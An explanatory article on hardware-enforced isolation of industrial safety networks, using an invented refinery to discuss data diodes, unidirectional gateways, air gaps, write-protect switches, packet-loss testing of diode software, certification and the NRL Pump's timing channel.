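# Unidirectional gateways and hardware-enforced isolation of safety-critical control networks

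## What does it mean to isolate a control network in hardware?

Hardware-enforced isolation protects industrial computers by physical means instead of software settings. The methods are mostly simple, such as leaving out a cable, using an optical fibre with a light source at only one end, or adding a switch that breaks the circuit needed to rewrite a program. They protect a control network, the network of computers and controllers that run a physical process such as a reactor or a refinery. Most industrial sites guard their control networks with firewalls, which are software. One-way hardware is rarer. According to *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026), it mostly protects nuclear power plants and government networks that handle classified information.

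The argument for isolating a control network in hardware is that software contains mistakes an attacker can exploit, whereas a missing cable has none. If that is right, such a barrier should hold however skilled the attacker is. The argument is much less obviously right for a whole plant, because measurements have to come out, and spare parts, software updates and maintenance staff have to go in.

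### The refinery at Marsh End

Marsh End is an invented refinery with a pressure vessel in which heavy oil reacts with hydrogen. The reaction gives off heat and speeds up as it gets hotter. A sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares it with a target, and a valve on the cooling line opens or closes in response. Loops like this are the basic components of industrial control systems, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in its 2023 guide to securing them. Operators in the control room follow the process on screens and change the targets. Engineers use a workstation to load new programs into the controllers.

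If the cooling fails, the vessel could overheat and burst, so Marsh End also has a dedicated safety controller that shuts the process down, or holds it safe, when measurements pass set limits. It has its own sensors and valves, and at a set temperature it cuts off the feed and vents the vessel, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. NIST notes that engineers historically kept safety systems physically separate from everything else, but that some modern ones exchange information with the control system. Marsh End's safety controller is one of these. It sits on the control network, reports its status to the operators' screens and takes new programs from the engineers' workstation. This is convenient, but it also gives an attacker a way to alter the safety controller. An attacker who only upsets the process will cause a shutdown, but one who alters the safety controller first may cause the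 vessel to burst.

The historian is a database that records the plant's measurements second by second, including every temperature, pressure and valve position. The business network is the ordinary office network, with its e-mail, accounts and internet connection.

People on the business network have good reasons to want the historian's data. Planners need to know how much fuel the plant made overnight. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022), a study of electricity networks, describes two other uses: fault-finding and predictive maintenance (replacing a part when its measurements begin to drift, before it breaks). Both work better when analysts can combine the control system's data with other data.

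Vendors want more than data. The firm that built Marsh End's hydrogen compressor would like to log in from its own offices to inspect and adjust the machine, which would save a site visit. NIST describes remote diagnosis and repair as common at the outlying sites of pipelines and power grids, usually over a separate modem or long-distance link. Remote repair needs a path by which an outsider's commands reach the machine, while the planners' request for a copy of the historian needs only an outward flow. A manager may miss this difference because both can look like requests for "connectivity".

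Such a path is dangerous because many older field devices in electricity networks cannot check who sent a command, as Chan and Zhou explain. These devices lack the computing power for cryptography, and they will take decades to leave service. On such a network, anyone who can deliver a well-formed message can trip a circuit breaker. Operators also cannot patch whenever they want, because outages in continuous processes often need days or weeks of planning, and NIST considers rebooting a component usually unacceptable. Known flaws can therefore remain for a long time, and much of the network's security depends on whatever protects its edge.

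### Four barriers, one of them software

The protected side is the network being defended, and the outside is every network beyond the barrier. Marsh End can choose from four kinds of barrier and combine them.

A firewall is a computer on the link between two networks that passes or blocks each message using a list of rules. Marsh End's rules might let the historian send updates to a copy on the business network and block everything else. Firewalls are cheap and familiar, and an administrator can change the rules in a minute when somebody needs a new connection.

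A data diode is a device whose hardware can carry signals in only one direction, typically as light along a fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Most network software relies on receiving replies, so vendors usually sell the diode as part of a unidirectional gateway, which adds software on each side to copy databases and services across it. NIST's glossary entry *Data Diode* lists the two terms as synonyms, while *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (Scott, 2015) distinguishes them. It is better to distinguish them because only the hardware guarantees one-way flow, and the software on either side can fail like any other software.

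An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between the protected network and the outside, so data crosses only when somebody physically carries it.

Hardware write protection is a switch, jumper (a small removable connector on a circuit board) or wire that electrically prevents changes to a device's program or settings. It is part of the device and does not block network traffic. When the switch on Marsh End's safety controller is locked, the controller still receives messages and reports its temperatures, but nobody can load a new program over the network.

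The most important difference is between the firewall and the other three. A firewall uses software to read an attacker's message and judge it. A flaw in that software could let the attacker take over the firewall and rewrite its rules, which is why Story and den Besten refuse to count a firewall as a diode, however strict its settings. Stevens (1999) raised the same concern in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, pointing to the number of firewall bugs on public mailing lists and doubting that anyone would ever be able to trust firewalls to a high level. An attacker may not need a bug, since Scott warns that a badly configured firewall can let through unwanted traffic, in some cases all of it.

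No sequence of bits can make a diode send data backwards, because its receiver has no light source. Chan and Zhou contrast this reliance on physical law with reliance on digital logic, and the International Society of Automation (ISA) also stresses that nobody can reprogram a diode to pass data both ways. Nor can any sequence of bits send a signal over a missing cable or through a write circuit that a switch has physically broken.

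A product's name does not show whether its isolation is enforced in hardware. Scott mentions products sold as data diodes that enforce the single direction with software rules. Similarly, a key switch on a controller may break a circuit, or it may only send the requested mode to the controller's software, which must then enforce it. A useful test is to assume that an attacker controls every program on both sides of the barrier and ask whether the barrier still holds. Stevens applied this test to an optical diode. Even with malicious software on both networks, nothing could travel backwards through the diode, so none of the software needed to be trustworthy.

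The test matters more when attackers can find flaws easily. Story and den Besten argue that the scarcity of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed, has protected most users so far. Zero-days take time and expertise to discover, so attackers save them for valuable targets. Story and den Besten also observe that artificial intelligence is speeding up their discovery. To the extent that a plant's firewall was safe because a way through it was hard to find, it is becoming less safe even though the firewall itself has not changed.

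### Which way the diode should point

Data diodes were first used to keep secrets. Scott reports a belief that governments have used them since the early 1980s, and Stevens cites a 1988 paper by Fred Cohen on "digital diodes". At Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, the need came from arms control. According to the laboratory's *One-way network link keeps systems secure*, Curt Nilsen, a manager there, used a light-emitting diode and a light detector to make unclassified monitoring data available to people working on classified computers. In Australia, Mark Anderson was the principal inventor, in 1992, of a system for reaching insecure networks from secure computers. More than 4,500 of the resulting devices were in daily use by October 2002, according to *Starlight*, a history from DST Group, Australia's defence science agency.

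In the classic military arrangement, data flows only from the less secret network to the more secret one. This follows rules that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote for the US Air Force in the 1970s. Every program and file has a secrecy level. A program may read only files at or below its own level and write only to files at or above it. Without the second rule, a malicious program running with a general's privileges could copy a secret plan into a public file. Together, the rules stop information from moving to a lower secrecy level. A diode pointing into the secret network enforces this between whole networks, and the secrets stay in even if an attacker has taken over the secret side.

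At a refinery, sabotage is a greater danger than disclosure. A false command to the cooling valve might destroy Marsh End, while publishing last night's temperatures would not. Kenneth Biba, working on the same family of military systems, noticed that the secrecy rules did not prevent sabotage, and proposed reversing them. He replaced the secrecy level with an integrity level, i(x), which is higher the more damage an improper change to x could do. Under Biba's strict policy, a program p may read a file f only if i(f) ≥ i(p), and may write to f only if i(f) ≤ i(p).

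Suppose that p reads file A and then writes file B. The reading rule gives i(p) ≤ i(A), and the writing rule gives i(B) ≤ i(p), so i(B) ≤ i(A). If a second program reads B and writes C, then i(C) ≤ i(A), and the same reasoning extends to a chain of any length, so data can never influence anything at a higher level than its source. If Marsh End's safety controller ranks above the business network, no series of transfers that starts on the business network can end in the safety controller, however skilled the attacker is. This assumes that somebody has assigned the levels correctly and that the rules govern every transfer, which they do not when an engineer carries a file across on a USB drive.

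A safety network should therefore point its diode outward. Stevens proposed this reversal for two networks of equal secrecy where one is under tighter control than the other. The tightly controlled side decides what to send, and nobody on the receiving side, including administrators, can send anything back through the link. Scott compares the two directions at an industrial plant. If the diode points outward, an intruder on the corporate network cannot use the link to scan the plant, flood it with traffic or control it. If the diode points inward, the intruder can still send attacks but gets no reply, so cannot learn whether they worked. This makes the link nearly useless for spying, but a saboteur may not need a reply. An inward-pointing diode at Marsh End would therefore protect its trade secrets but leave its pressure vessel exposed.

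Biba's rules block useful messages along with harmful ones. The business office cannot send Marsh End its production plan over the link, so somebody has to read the plan and enter it by hand. Chan and Zhou expect feedback to travel this way, through people, wherever a diode protects a control system. If a network's data must be kept secret from a neighbouring network whose own data cannot be trusted, the secrecy rules forbid traffic in one direction and the integrity rules forbid it in the other, so only an air gap satisfies both. Nuclear plants extend the same ordering to a series of nested zones.

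### Five attack paths

An attack path is a route by which an attacker could affect a device. Marsh End's safety controller has five. The most obvious is the wired network, from an office computer through the historian's link to the controller. The second is wireless, through any radio on the protected side, including a forgotten one built into a printer or sensor. The third is removable media, which here includes USB drives, discs, memory cards and the portable computers that maintenance staff carry between networks. The fourth is the supply chain, through hardware or software that somebody altered before it reached the plant. The fifth is physical access to the cabinet by an intruder or an employee.

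The table assumes properly built barriers, with the diode pointing outward.

| Attack path | Firewall | Data diode | Air gap | Hardware write protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired network | Filters it, unless someone subverts or misconfigures the firewall | Closes the inward direction on that link | Closes it | Blocks reprogramming, not other commands |
| Wireless | Filters only what passes through the firewall | No effect | Closes it, if no radio remains | Blocks reprogramming, not other commands |
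| Removable media | No effect | No effect | No effect, and staff may carry more of it | Blocks reprogramming while locked |
| Supply chain | May block orders to a hidden implant | Blocks orders over that link, not an implant that needs none | Blocks network orders, not an implant that needs none | No effect on what was already inside |
| Physical access | No effect | No effect | No effect | Weak, since the intruder can reach the switch |

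The diode is very strong on one row of the table and does little on the rest. Even in that row, it protects only a single cable. Stevens says explicitly that it does not protect any other connection the network may have, and that the device usually needs guarding against anyone who might rewire or bypass it. If the compressor's maker still has a modem line into Marsh End, left over from a repair some years ago, the diode on the historian's link does not block traffic over that line.

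Write protection has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Of the four measures, only it counters a contaminated maintenance laptop plugged directly into the safety controller, but it protects only the device with the switch and leaves the ordinary controllers open to a false target temperature. Marsh End could reasonably fit both, with a diode at the edge of the control network and a locked switch on the safety controller. Its engineers would still have to unlock the switch for each legitimate change to the safety program, and they would load the new program from a laptop that might itself be contaminated.

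## How does a data diode send data one way and still deliver it reliably?

At Marsh End, a data diode would sit on the link between the historian on the control network and a copy of it on the business network. The hardware is simple, and a working version can cost less than $100, but the software is harder because it has to deliver the data without any replies.

### One fibre, lit from one end

Optical fibre links normally use two fibres, one for each direction. The device at each end has a light source for sending and a light sensor for receiving. The sender varies the light to represent ones and zeros, and the sensor at the other end turns the flashes back into electrical pulses. Stevens made a diode by leaving out one fibre. At Marsh End, the remaining fibre would run from a light source on the protected side to a sensor outside.

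Somebody could plug the missing fibre back in, so commercial products leave out components too. Ginter, in *Unidirectional Security Gateways*, describes a typical product as two boxes joined by a fibre, one with no light sensor and the other with no light source. (Ginter works for Waterfall, which sells such gateways.) The *Data Diode Security Target*, a specification for the security certification of one product, describes a product whose two halves also have separate circuit boards and power supplies.

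Fibre suits this purpose better than copper because an inspector can see which part sends and which part receives. Modern copper ports can automatically switch which wires they send on, and faster copper links send and receive on all their wires at once. *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode* describes a diode that Gleeson and Donovan built from spare parts at Australia's nuclear research organisation, which uses a data diode to take data out of the control system of its OPAL research reactor. In a fibre module they took apart, the light source and the sensor sat on visibly separate circuits. Some fibre modules send and receive through the same optical component, and Stevens rules these out.

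### Why ordinary equipment shuts the link down

Removing a fibre is not enough to make a working diode. Scott tried it with two media converters, small boxes that join a copper network cable to a fibre. The link light went out, Windows showed the network as disconnected, and no data crossed in either direction. Network hardware uses incoming light to detect whether the other end is working. The sending converter no longer received any, so it treated the whole link as broken.

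Several other features can also stop a one-way link from working. Many devices negotiate a speed with the other end before they bring up a link, and Gleeson and Donovan had to turn this off because the negotiation could never finish. A do-it-yourself data diode guide on GitHub describes Far End Fault, which makes a media converter stop sending as soon as it stops receiving. Most modern converters have this feature, but only some have a switch to disable it.

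Some network switches even detect and disable one-way links, because these can cause a network failure. Networks often include spare cables, which form loops. A switch stops messages circling endlessly by blocking one port on the loop for as long as regular messages arrive there from its neighbour. If the fibre carrying those messages fails while the other direction still works, the switch eventually opens the port, and the circling traffic can bring the network down. Cisco's *Configure the UDLD Protocol Feature* describes the countermeasure, Unidirectional Link Detection (UDLD), in which each port sends its identity and checks that its neighbour repeats it back. In the stricter of two modes, the switch disables the port when the repeats stop. *RFC 5171* (Foschiano, 2008) gives the protocol's purpose as detecting and disabling one-way connections before they cause such loops. UDLD cannot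 distinguish a data diode from this fault, so Gleeson and Donovan had to turn it off as well.

To supply the missing light, Stevens and Scott each added a third transmitter that only shines into the sender's dark sensor. Gleeson and Donovan advise placing it on the sending side, so that it cannot become a return path. Story and den Besten instead used an optical splitter, an unpowered component that divides the light from one fibre between two others. It carried the sender's light to both the receiver's sensor and the sender's own sensor. The returned light satisfied the check for a working link, and the negotiation succeeded. They covered the receiver's unused light source with electrical tape. In spring 2025 the two converters and the splitter cost about $70.

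### What fails without replies

Scott's data did not arrive even with the link up, because the sender did not have the hardware address of the receiving network card. Networks carry data in packets, small blocks that each include an address. A sender normally gets this address by broadcasting a request, to which the receiver replies. A diode blocks the reply, so Scott entered the address by hand. Some programs avoid the lookup by sending to a broadcast address, which every machine on the link accepts.

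The next obstacle is the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which most network programs use. TCP begins with a handshake in which the sender asks for a connection, the receiver agrees and the sender confirms. After that, the receiver acknowledges the data it gets, and the sender resends anything the receiver has not acknowledged. Over a diode, the handshake stops after its first message, and the sender never sends any data.

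Diodes therefore use the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which sends packets without a handshake or acknowledgements. UDP does not detect missing packets or put late ones back in order. Many programs that use UDP add replies of their own. Scott chose a very simple UDP file-transfer protocol, but it failed because the standard Windows program waits for an acknowledgement after every packet. Scott wrote a replacement that waits ten milliseconds instead. It worked, but with 512 bytes in each packet it could send at most 51 kilobytes a second, so a one-gigabyte backup would take more than five hours.

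### From the historian to its copy

Marsh End cannot rewrite all its industrial software to work without replies, but a unidirectional gateway lets it keep that software. The gateway runs a separate two-way exchange on each side of the diode and sends data across the diode in only one direction. Ginter describes this process for a historian database.

Suppose the sensor in the pressure vessel reads 391 °C at 03:14:07, and the historian on the control network stores the reading. The gateway's sending software, on a computer inside the control network, logs in to the historian like any other user and requests new records. This exchange can use TCP because the replies stay inside the control network. The software then puts the sensor's name, the time and the value into packets for the one-way link. OPSWAT's *TCP Streaming with MetaDefender Optical Diode* describes a private packet format that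 ordinary network equipment cannot forward.

The packets cross the fibre as light. Outside the control network, the receiving software unpacks the record, logs in to a second historian on the business network and inserts 391 °C with the original time, 03:14:07. Planners and analysts use only this copy. If an intruder corrupts it, the original is unaffected. Ginter notes that the control network cannot detect whether the receiving equipment is switched on.

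The software at each end must suit the product it copies, so a gateway supports a fixed list of services. Owl Cyber Defense's *Data Diode Solutions Suite* (2025) lists e-mail, file transfer, clock signals and a dedicated service for the PI historian, among others. Some industrial instruments have no second database into which the gateway could insert records. Ginter explains that the receiving software can instead store the latest readings and answer queries as the instrument would.

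Other programs need to open a TCP connection to a distant server, so the gateway's software on the protected side imitates that server, completing the handshake and returning acknowledgements, as Chan and Zhou describe. These acknowledgements show only that the data reached the near side of the diode, and the program will not resend anything lost after that point. The manual for Cogent DataHub, which passes live and historical data through diodes, states that zero loss cannot be guaranteed. It also warns that the sender must renew the connection from time to time in case the receiver has failed and restarted. Everything sent between the failure and the next renewal is lost.

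The sender cannot detect a loss, so the receiver has to. Stevens gave every message and file a serial number so that software on the receiving side could list the gaps. For greater reliability, Stevens suggested that the sender also transmit regular summaries of what it had sent. A missing summary would itself reveal a fault. Someone then has to tell the sending side what to repeat, which at Marsh End could be done by telephone. Stevens insists that this message must not travel electronically, because that would create a return path.

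The sending side can resend only the data it has stored. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' *Arbit Data Diode* (2021) sets the minimum disk space at twice the daily traffic multiplied by the number of days to keep. If Marsh End sent 50 gigabytes a day and kept a week of data, it would need at least 700 gigabytes.

### Where the packets disappear

Asking for repeats by telephone is practical only if losses are rare. Packets can be lost even on a short fibre with no other traffic. *Packet loss (almost) explained*, a note from a project that publishes designs for home-made diodes, traces the problem to the receiving computer. The computer's operating system queues arriving packets for the receiving program to read. If the program falls behind, the queue fills up and the operating system discards whatever arrives next. With TCP the sender would slow down, but over a diode it carries on at the same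 speed.

To measure how much this matters, Story and den Besten connected two small Linux computers, and later two Mac minis, through their $70 diode. In each trial the sender transmitted one gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data, and a script compared checksums, short fingerprints of the data, from the two ends. They ran 10,000 trials of each configuration. Their own test program, with a core of 44 lines, recorded every packet so they could see which ones were missing.

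The minimal program failed in 18,484 of 400,000 Linux trials. The receiving queue had overflowed in all but eight of those failures. A slow receiving program caused 99.99% of the packet loss. Story and den Besten could trace the remaining loss, about one packet in 50 million, only to the operating system or the hardware.

The 99.99% figure partly reflects the choice of tests. According to the results tables, three of the forty Linux configurations produced 18,224 of the failures. One sent small packets at full speed, and the other two used a receiving program that could not read new packets while writing out old ones. But overflow also caused most failures in much better configurations. With large packets sent at full speed and a receiving program that handled reading and writing separately, only 25 of 30,000 transfers failed, 24 of them because of overflow.

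A larger queue made transfers much more reliable. Linux normally limits programs without administrator rights to a queue of 213 kilobytes. With small packets at full speed, only 9.85% of transfers succeeded with that queue, but 99.99% succeeded when Story and den Besten used administrator rights to enlarge it to 8.4 megabytes. Larger packets also helped on Linux, because the receiving program had fewer of them to handle. With the small queue and packets of about 65 kilobytes, 99.95% of full-speed transfers succeeded. On the Macs, the largest packets sometimes did worse than medium-sized ones.

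The usual advice is to slow the sender down. Stevens built in adjustable delays, and OPSWAT's *TCP/UDP Streams* recommends limiting the sender's bit rate. Story and den Besten found that this mostly works. At 500 megabits a second, every Linux transfer arrived as long as the receiving program did not have to stop reading in order to write. When it did have to stop, the success rate fell from 99.61% at full speed to 32.62% at 500 megabits a second. Marsh End's engineers would therefore need to test any rate limit with the receiving program they intend to use.

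### Will a one-gigabyte file arrive whole?

A loss rate that sounds tiny can still ruin a large file. In packets of 1,400 bytes, a one-gigabyte backup takes n = 1,000,000,000 / 1,400 ≈ 714,000 packets. Suppose that each packet has an independent chance p of one in a million of disappearing. The whole file arrives with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np) = e^(−0.714) ≈ 0.49

So about half of all backups would arrive damaged. At the one-in-50-million rate that Story and den Besten measured for losses other than overflow, almost 99% would arrive intact.

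Data loss does less harm to the historian's records, because each reading is useful without the others. If Marsh End sent 1,000 readings a second, it would lose about 86 of the day's 86.4 million readings at a loss rate of one in a million. A planner would barely notice the gaps, whereas one missing packet can make a compressed backup unreadable.

One remedy is to send the file twice. If the receiver can only accept or reject a complete copy, the transfer still fails 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 26% of the time, when both copies are damaged. Filling the gaps in one copy from the other works much better. A packet is then missing only if both its copies are lost, a one-in-a-trillion chance, and the file fails about once in 1.4 million transfers.

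This result depends on the losses being independent, and Story and den Besten found that they are not. A full queue discards several packets in a row. Three failed Mac transfers each lost a single run of 13 to 80 adjacent packets. On Linux, trials with losses that overflow did not explain lost up to 109 packets, all adjacent or close together.

Suppose, then, that Marsh End still loses one packet in a million on average, but always in runs of ten. The runs are ten times rarer than single losses would be, so a file sent once now arrives whole 93% of the time. Sending each packet twice in immediate succession lowers that to about 87%, because a run of ten removes both copies of at least four packets, and doubling the number of packets on the link doubles the number of runs. If the second copy instead follows 100 packets after the first, a single run cannot remove both, and the file almost always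 arrives whole.

Story and den Besten built this spacing into *pydiode*, the program they wrote after their measurements. It divides the data into chunks of 100 packets and by default sends each chunk twice before starting the next. Every packet carries its position in the chunk, so the receiver can combine the two copies and recover from a run of up to 100 lost packets. A checksum at the end lets the receiver detect any remaining error.

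Repetition doubles the traffic. Forward error correction can add less, by sending repair data that the receiver can use to rebuild missing packets. In the simplest version, the sender follows packets A and B with a third packet, A ⊕ B, which has a 1 wherever A and B differ and a 0 wherever they match. If A is lost, the receiver can calculate it as B ⊕ (A ⊕ B). This adds 50% more traffic and protects against the loss of any one of the three packets. Reed–Solomon codes, which Gleeson and Donovan recommend, extend the idea to larger groups. The sender calculates m repair packets from k data packets, and the receiver can rebuild the data from any k of the k + m packets.

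This method can also fail when losses are clustered, if too many fall in one group. *lidi*, an open-source program for diodes, groups packets into blocks of about 500 and by default adds 2% repair data, or about ten packets per block. In the tests at that setting, the failed transfers had lost a median of 57 packets, while the few that recovered from losses had lost a median of 2.5. With 50% repair data, lidi recovered every transfer that lost packets, despite a median loss of 52.

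### Comparing the programs

Story and den Besten compared pydiode and lidi with two older programs, netcat and UDPcast. Netcat is a general-purpose tool that comes with many Linux systems and has no protection against loss. UDPcast offers a rate limit and forward error correction. The table gives their Linux results from 10,000 one-gigabit transfers per configuration.

| Program | Success with little or no protection | Fastest setting with no failures | Average time at that setting |
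|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | 93.89% | None (no settings to improve reliability) | – |
| UDPcast | 77–83% without error correction | 750 megabits a second, 32 repair packets for every 128 data packets | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 99.29% with the default 2% repair data | 50% repair data | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | 99.62% at full speed, each chunk sent once | Full speed, each chunk sent twice | 2.35 s |

A success rate of 93.89% means that 611 of netcat's 10,000 transfers failed. It is convenient for checking that a new diode works, but Marsh End could not rely on it for backups. The other three can all be reliable, though the best error correction did not guarantee the best speed. UDPcast's reliable setting added only 25% extra traffic but was still the slowest of the three. Story and den Besten suggest that UDPcast would be more reliable if it could send larger packets. Their own minimal program used no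 error correction or repetition, but completed every transfer in 2.45 seconds by sending large packets at a limited rate and reading them promptly.

Zero failures in 10,000 trials is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about three in 10,000. One configuration of the minimal program appears in two of the results tables, with one failure in the first and none in the second.

Marsh End would also need to know how a program behaves when a transfer fails. Lidi's receiver kept waiting for the missing data until the researchers ended it after 60 seconds. UDPcast's receiver once waited for hours, apparently because it had missed the opening packet. An unattended link therefore needs something on the outside that detects a stalled receiver and restarts it.

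The choice among the three reliable programs may also depend on operating system and code size. Only UDPcast runs on Windows. Story and den Besten also counted the lines of code that a security reviewer would have to read: 1,887 for pydiode, 7,709 for UDPcast, and 3,592 for lidi, plus 887,355 in lidi's dependencies. Review matters because part of this software runs inside the control network, where the diode would not protect against tampered code.

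Story and den Besten tested no commercial gateways, and they note that vendors publish no reliability figures for comparison. Most of their transfers lasted only a few seconds, while Marsh End's historian would need to send data for years. When they left the Mac minis sending continuously, the machines crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours.

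## What does a one-way link guarantee, and what undoes the guarantee?

Marsh End gives up replies, and in return nothing done outside can change the state of the protected side through the diode, even if an attacker controls every computer outside. This guarantee covers only influence that comes through the diode, and most designs that undo it add another way in.

### Why the attacker's skill does not matter

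Let s(t) be the complete state of the protected side at time t: every program, setting and stored reading, including the gateway's sending software. Let o(t) be the state of everything outside, and a(t) whatever an attacker does there. Finally, let u(t) be everything that reaches the protected side by other routes, such as an operator's keystrokes or a file on a USB drive. With an outward-pointing diode, the two sides develop like this:

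s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t))

o(t+1) = G(o(t), s(t), a(t))

Neither o nor a appears in the first line. Suppose the plant runs twice from the same starting state s(0) and with the same u, once with no attacker and once with an attacker in full control of the outside. F has the same inputs both times, so s(1) is the same, then s(2), and so on for as long as the plant runs. This holds however skilled the attacker is, because a(t) has no effect on s.

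The hardware alone keeps o out of F, so the gateway's software does not affect this result. The sending software is part of F. If somebody tampered with it before installation, F may be dangerous, but o and a are still not among its inputs. The receiving software is part of o.

Some makers therefore leave out everything that an attacker could reprogram. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes the diode as a metal box with no software, firmware, memory or settings. Other products contain programmable parts. *WF-600 Waterfall-Security Unidirectional Security Gateway Security Target* (Waterfall Security Solutions, 2024) describes two circuit boards with firmware, each attached to an ordinary computer. The sending board has a laser and the receiving board has a light sensor, so even malicious firmware could not send light backwards.

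### What the guarantee leaves open

An intruder outside can still falsify the copy of the historian, so that it shows 391 °C while the vessel is at 440 °C. This can affect the industrial process if someone inside acts on what the copy shows, though Ginter considers attacks on the copy immaterial to the process. Ginter also describes a form of remote support in which a vendor's engineers watch a live picture of a plant's screen through the gateway and give advice by telephone. If an intruder altered the picture, an honest engineer might recommend a dangerous change and an operator might type it in. The operator's keystrokes, part of u(t), would then depend on o(t). Marsh End's operators can guard against this by checking any advice against their own screens, which the intruder cannot alter through the diode.

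The intruder can also cut off the feed by crashing the receiving computer. The guarantee does not cover delivery, which Waterfall leaves to the software and staff on either side. A company that uses the copy for billing or fault-finding may lose money when the feed stops, even though the refinery keeps running safely.

The diode also does not control anything within the protected side, which may be larger than one plant. Ginter describes a private network that links plants to a central engineering office and has only a one-way connection to the outside. The guarantee holds for that whole network. But if a contractor connects an infected laptop to the network at the engineering office, the malware can spread to every plant without passing through the diode.

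### What evaluators test

Buyers can check the one-way claim through the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The maker writes a security target, a document that states the claim, the threats and the conditions the customer must meet. A licensed laboratory examines the design and tests samples, and a certification body oversees the work and issues the certificate. The evaluation assurance level, or EAL, indicates how rigorously the laboratory checked the claim, not how much the claim covers. EAL7, the highest level, requires a formally verified design, including a mathematical model of the security policy. This is feasible for the Fort Fox diode because its policy has only two rules: information may flow from the sending side to the receiving side, and may not flow back.

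Ton (2023) summarised the tests for the Dutch certification scheme in *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10*. The evaluators spent all ten days of testing trying to disturb the device physically. According to Ton, the port facing the receiving network contains a light receiver whose electrical output is not connected to anything. An attacker might still shine light into it, hoping that the resulting current would leave a trace in the power supply. The evaluators used a network analyser, which measures how much a signal weakens between two points, to follow signals from this receiver to the power connections. They confirmed that no signal from the receiving network could reach the device's other interfaces.

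The table compares the Fort Fox and Waterfall products with a third, described in Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (2025). A plus sign means the maker added requirements to the standard level.

| Product | Level | What the evaluation covers | What the customer must ensure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Fox | EAL7+ | The whole box | No other link between the networks, physical protection, and a power supply that the receiving network cannot control |
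| Arbit 10GbE | EAL7+ | A plug-in optical module with no software | An installer trained to prevent signal leakage, physical protection, and a 3.3-volt supply within 5% |
| Waterfall WF-600 | EAL4+ | The two circuit boards, but not the attached computers or their software | No other link between the networks, controlled access, and staff who will not bypass the device |

Despite its lower level, the WF-600 has added requirements that include an analysis of whether it resists attackers with high skill and motivation, so the level does not imply that its makers assumed weaker attackers. Arbit likewise assumes highly capable attackers on both networks. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified the Arbit module until February 2031 (BSI, 2026).

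TrustCB's *Certificate* (2023) for the Fort Fox diode covers only particular versions in the configuration that the laboratory evaluated, and TrustCB gives no warranty. Countries in the wider international agreement recognise the evaluation only up to EAL2, and those in the European agreement only up to EAL4, so a foreign buyer who wants EAL7 has to trust the Dutch scheme directly.

The larger gap is the conditions that the customer must meet. Ton calls the Fort Fox diode "critically dependent" on how it is delivered and on its surroundings, and van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh warn that not following the installation instructions invalidates the security claims. No laboratory visits Marsh End to check for other cables. NATO deals with this by requiring a separate security accreditation for every installation of the Arbit diode, according to the catalogue entry *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE 802*.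 Nuclear regulators also do not accept a diode alone as sufficient protection.

### The Pump, which lets acknowledgements back

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes a device meant to recover the reliability lost with a one-way link. The device sends messages from a less secret network, Low, to a more secret one, High, and sends only acknowledgements back.

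Low sends a message to the Pump, which puts it in a buffer and acknowledges it. Separately, the Pump passes the oldest message in the buffer to High and deletes it once High confirms receipt. High's confirmation never reaches Low, which gets acknowledgements only from the Pump. But when the buffer is full, the Pump cannot accept another message until High takes one, so High controls when Low's next acknowledgement arrives.

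Two malicious programs, one on each side, can use the timing of acknowledgements to send data from High to Low. The program on High refuses messages until the buffer is full. The program on Low then sends one more message and times the acknowledgement. The program on High makes it wait T, the shortest possible time, to signal 0, or 2T to signal 1. Each acknowledged message refills the buffer, so the programs can repeat this indefinitely.

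To find the capacity of this hidden channel, Kang and Moskowitz counted the sequences that take exactly time k, written N(k). Every sequence ends in a 0 or a 1, so

N(k) = N(k − T) + N(k − 2T)

This gives 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 sequences lasting T, 2T, 3T, 4T and 5T respectively. These are Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor approaching (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618 at each step. The capacity is the base-two logarithm of this factor per interval T, or about 0.69/T bits per unit of time. If T were one millisecond, the programs could send 694 bits a second. Using waits of 3T, 4T and so on as further symbols raises the limit to 1/T, or 1,000 bits a second.

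The Pump counters covert signalling by adding random delays to its acknowledgements. This makes a message encoded in their timing harder to read without changing the average delay in ordinary use, but it does not remove the covert channel. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012) analysed a signalling scheme that still carries information at a steady rate if the random delays have an upper limit, but can deliver only a finite number of bits if they don't.

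Leaking a finite number of bits may be acceptable when the aim is to keep secrets, because a few bits reveal little of a large database. The same limit is less reassuring at Marsh End, where data flows outward and acknowledgements would therefore flow inward. An acknowledgement's timing cannot reprogram a controller, but a program hidden inside the control network could read it, and one bit is enough to trigger that program. An outsider could also stop accepting data until the buffer filled and the sender had to wait, and in either case o(t) would become an input to F.

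Unlike a diode, the Pump also needs a trusted mechanism to ensure that it returns only acknowledgements. In *The Pump*, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck (2005) report that its developers had trouble with both manufacturing and certification when turning it into a product.

### Diodes that point inward

Marsh End needs security patches, and an inward-pointing diode would be a convenient way to deliver them. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh list software updates among the uses of the Fort Fox diode, but they also state that the customer here relies only on the claim that secrets stay in. The diode would not stop a malicious patch from entering.

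Waterfall's security target treats attacks that travel in the permitted direction as a separate threat. The lack of replies gives some protection, because most network attacks need feedback from the system they attack. For attacks that don't need feedback, Waterfall relies on software that filters or transforms the data, but the evaluators did not examine that software.

If Marsh End added an inward diode for patches beside the outward one for its historian, it would lose even this partial protection. An attacker could send something in through one diode and see the result through the other. Each diode would still work as tested in the laboratory, but together they would form a two-way link. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh rule this out by requiring every diode between the two networks to point the same way.

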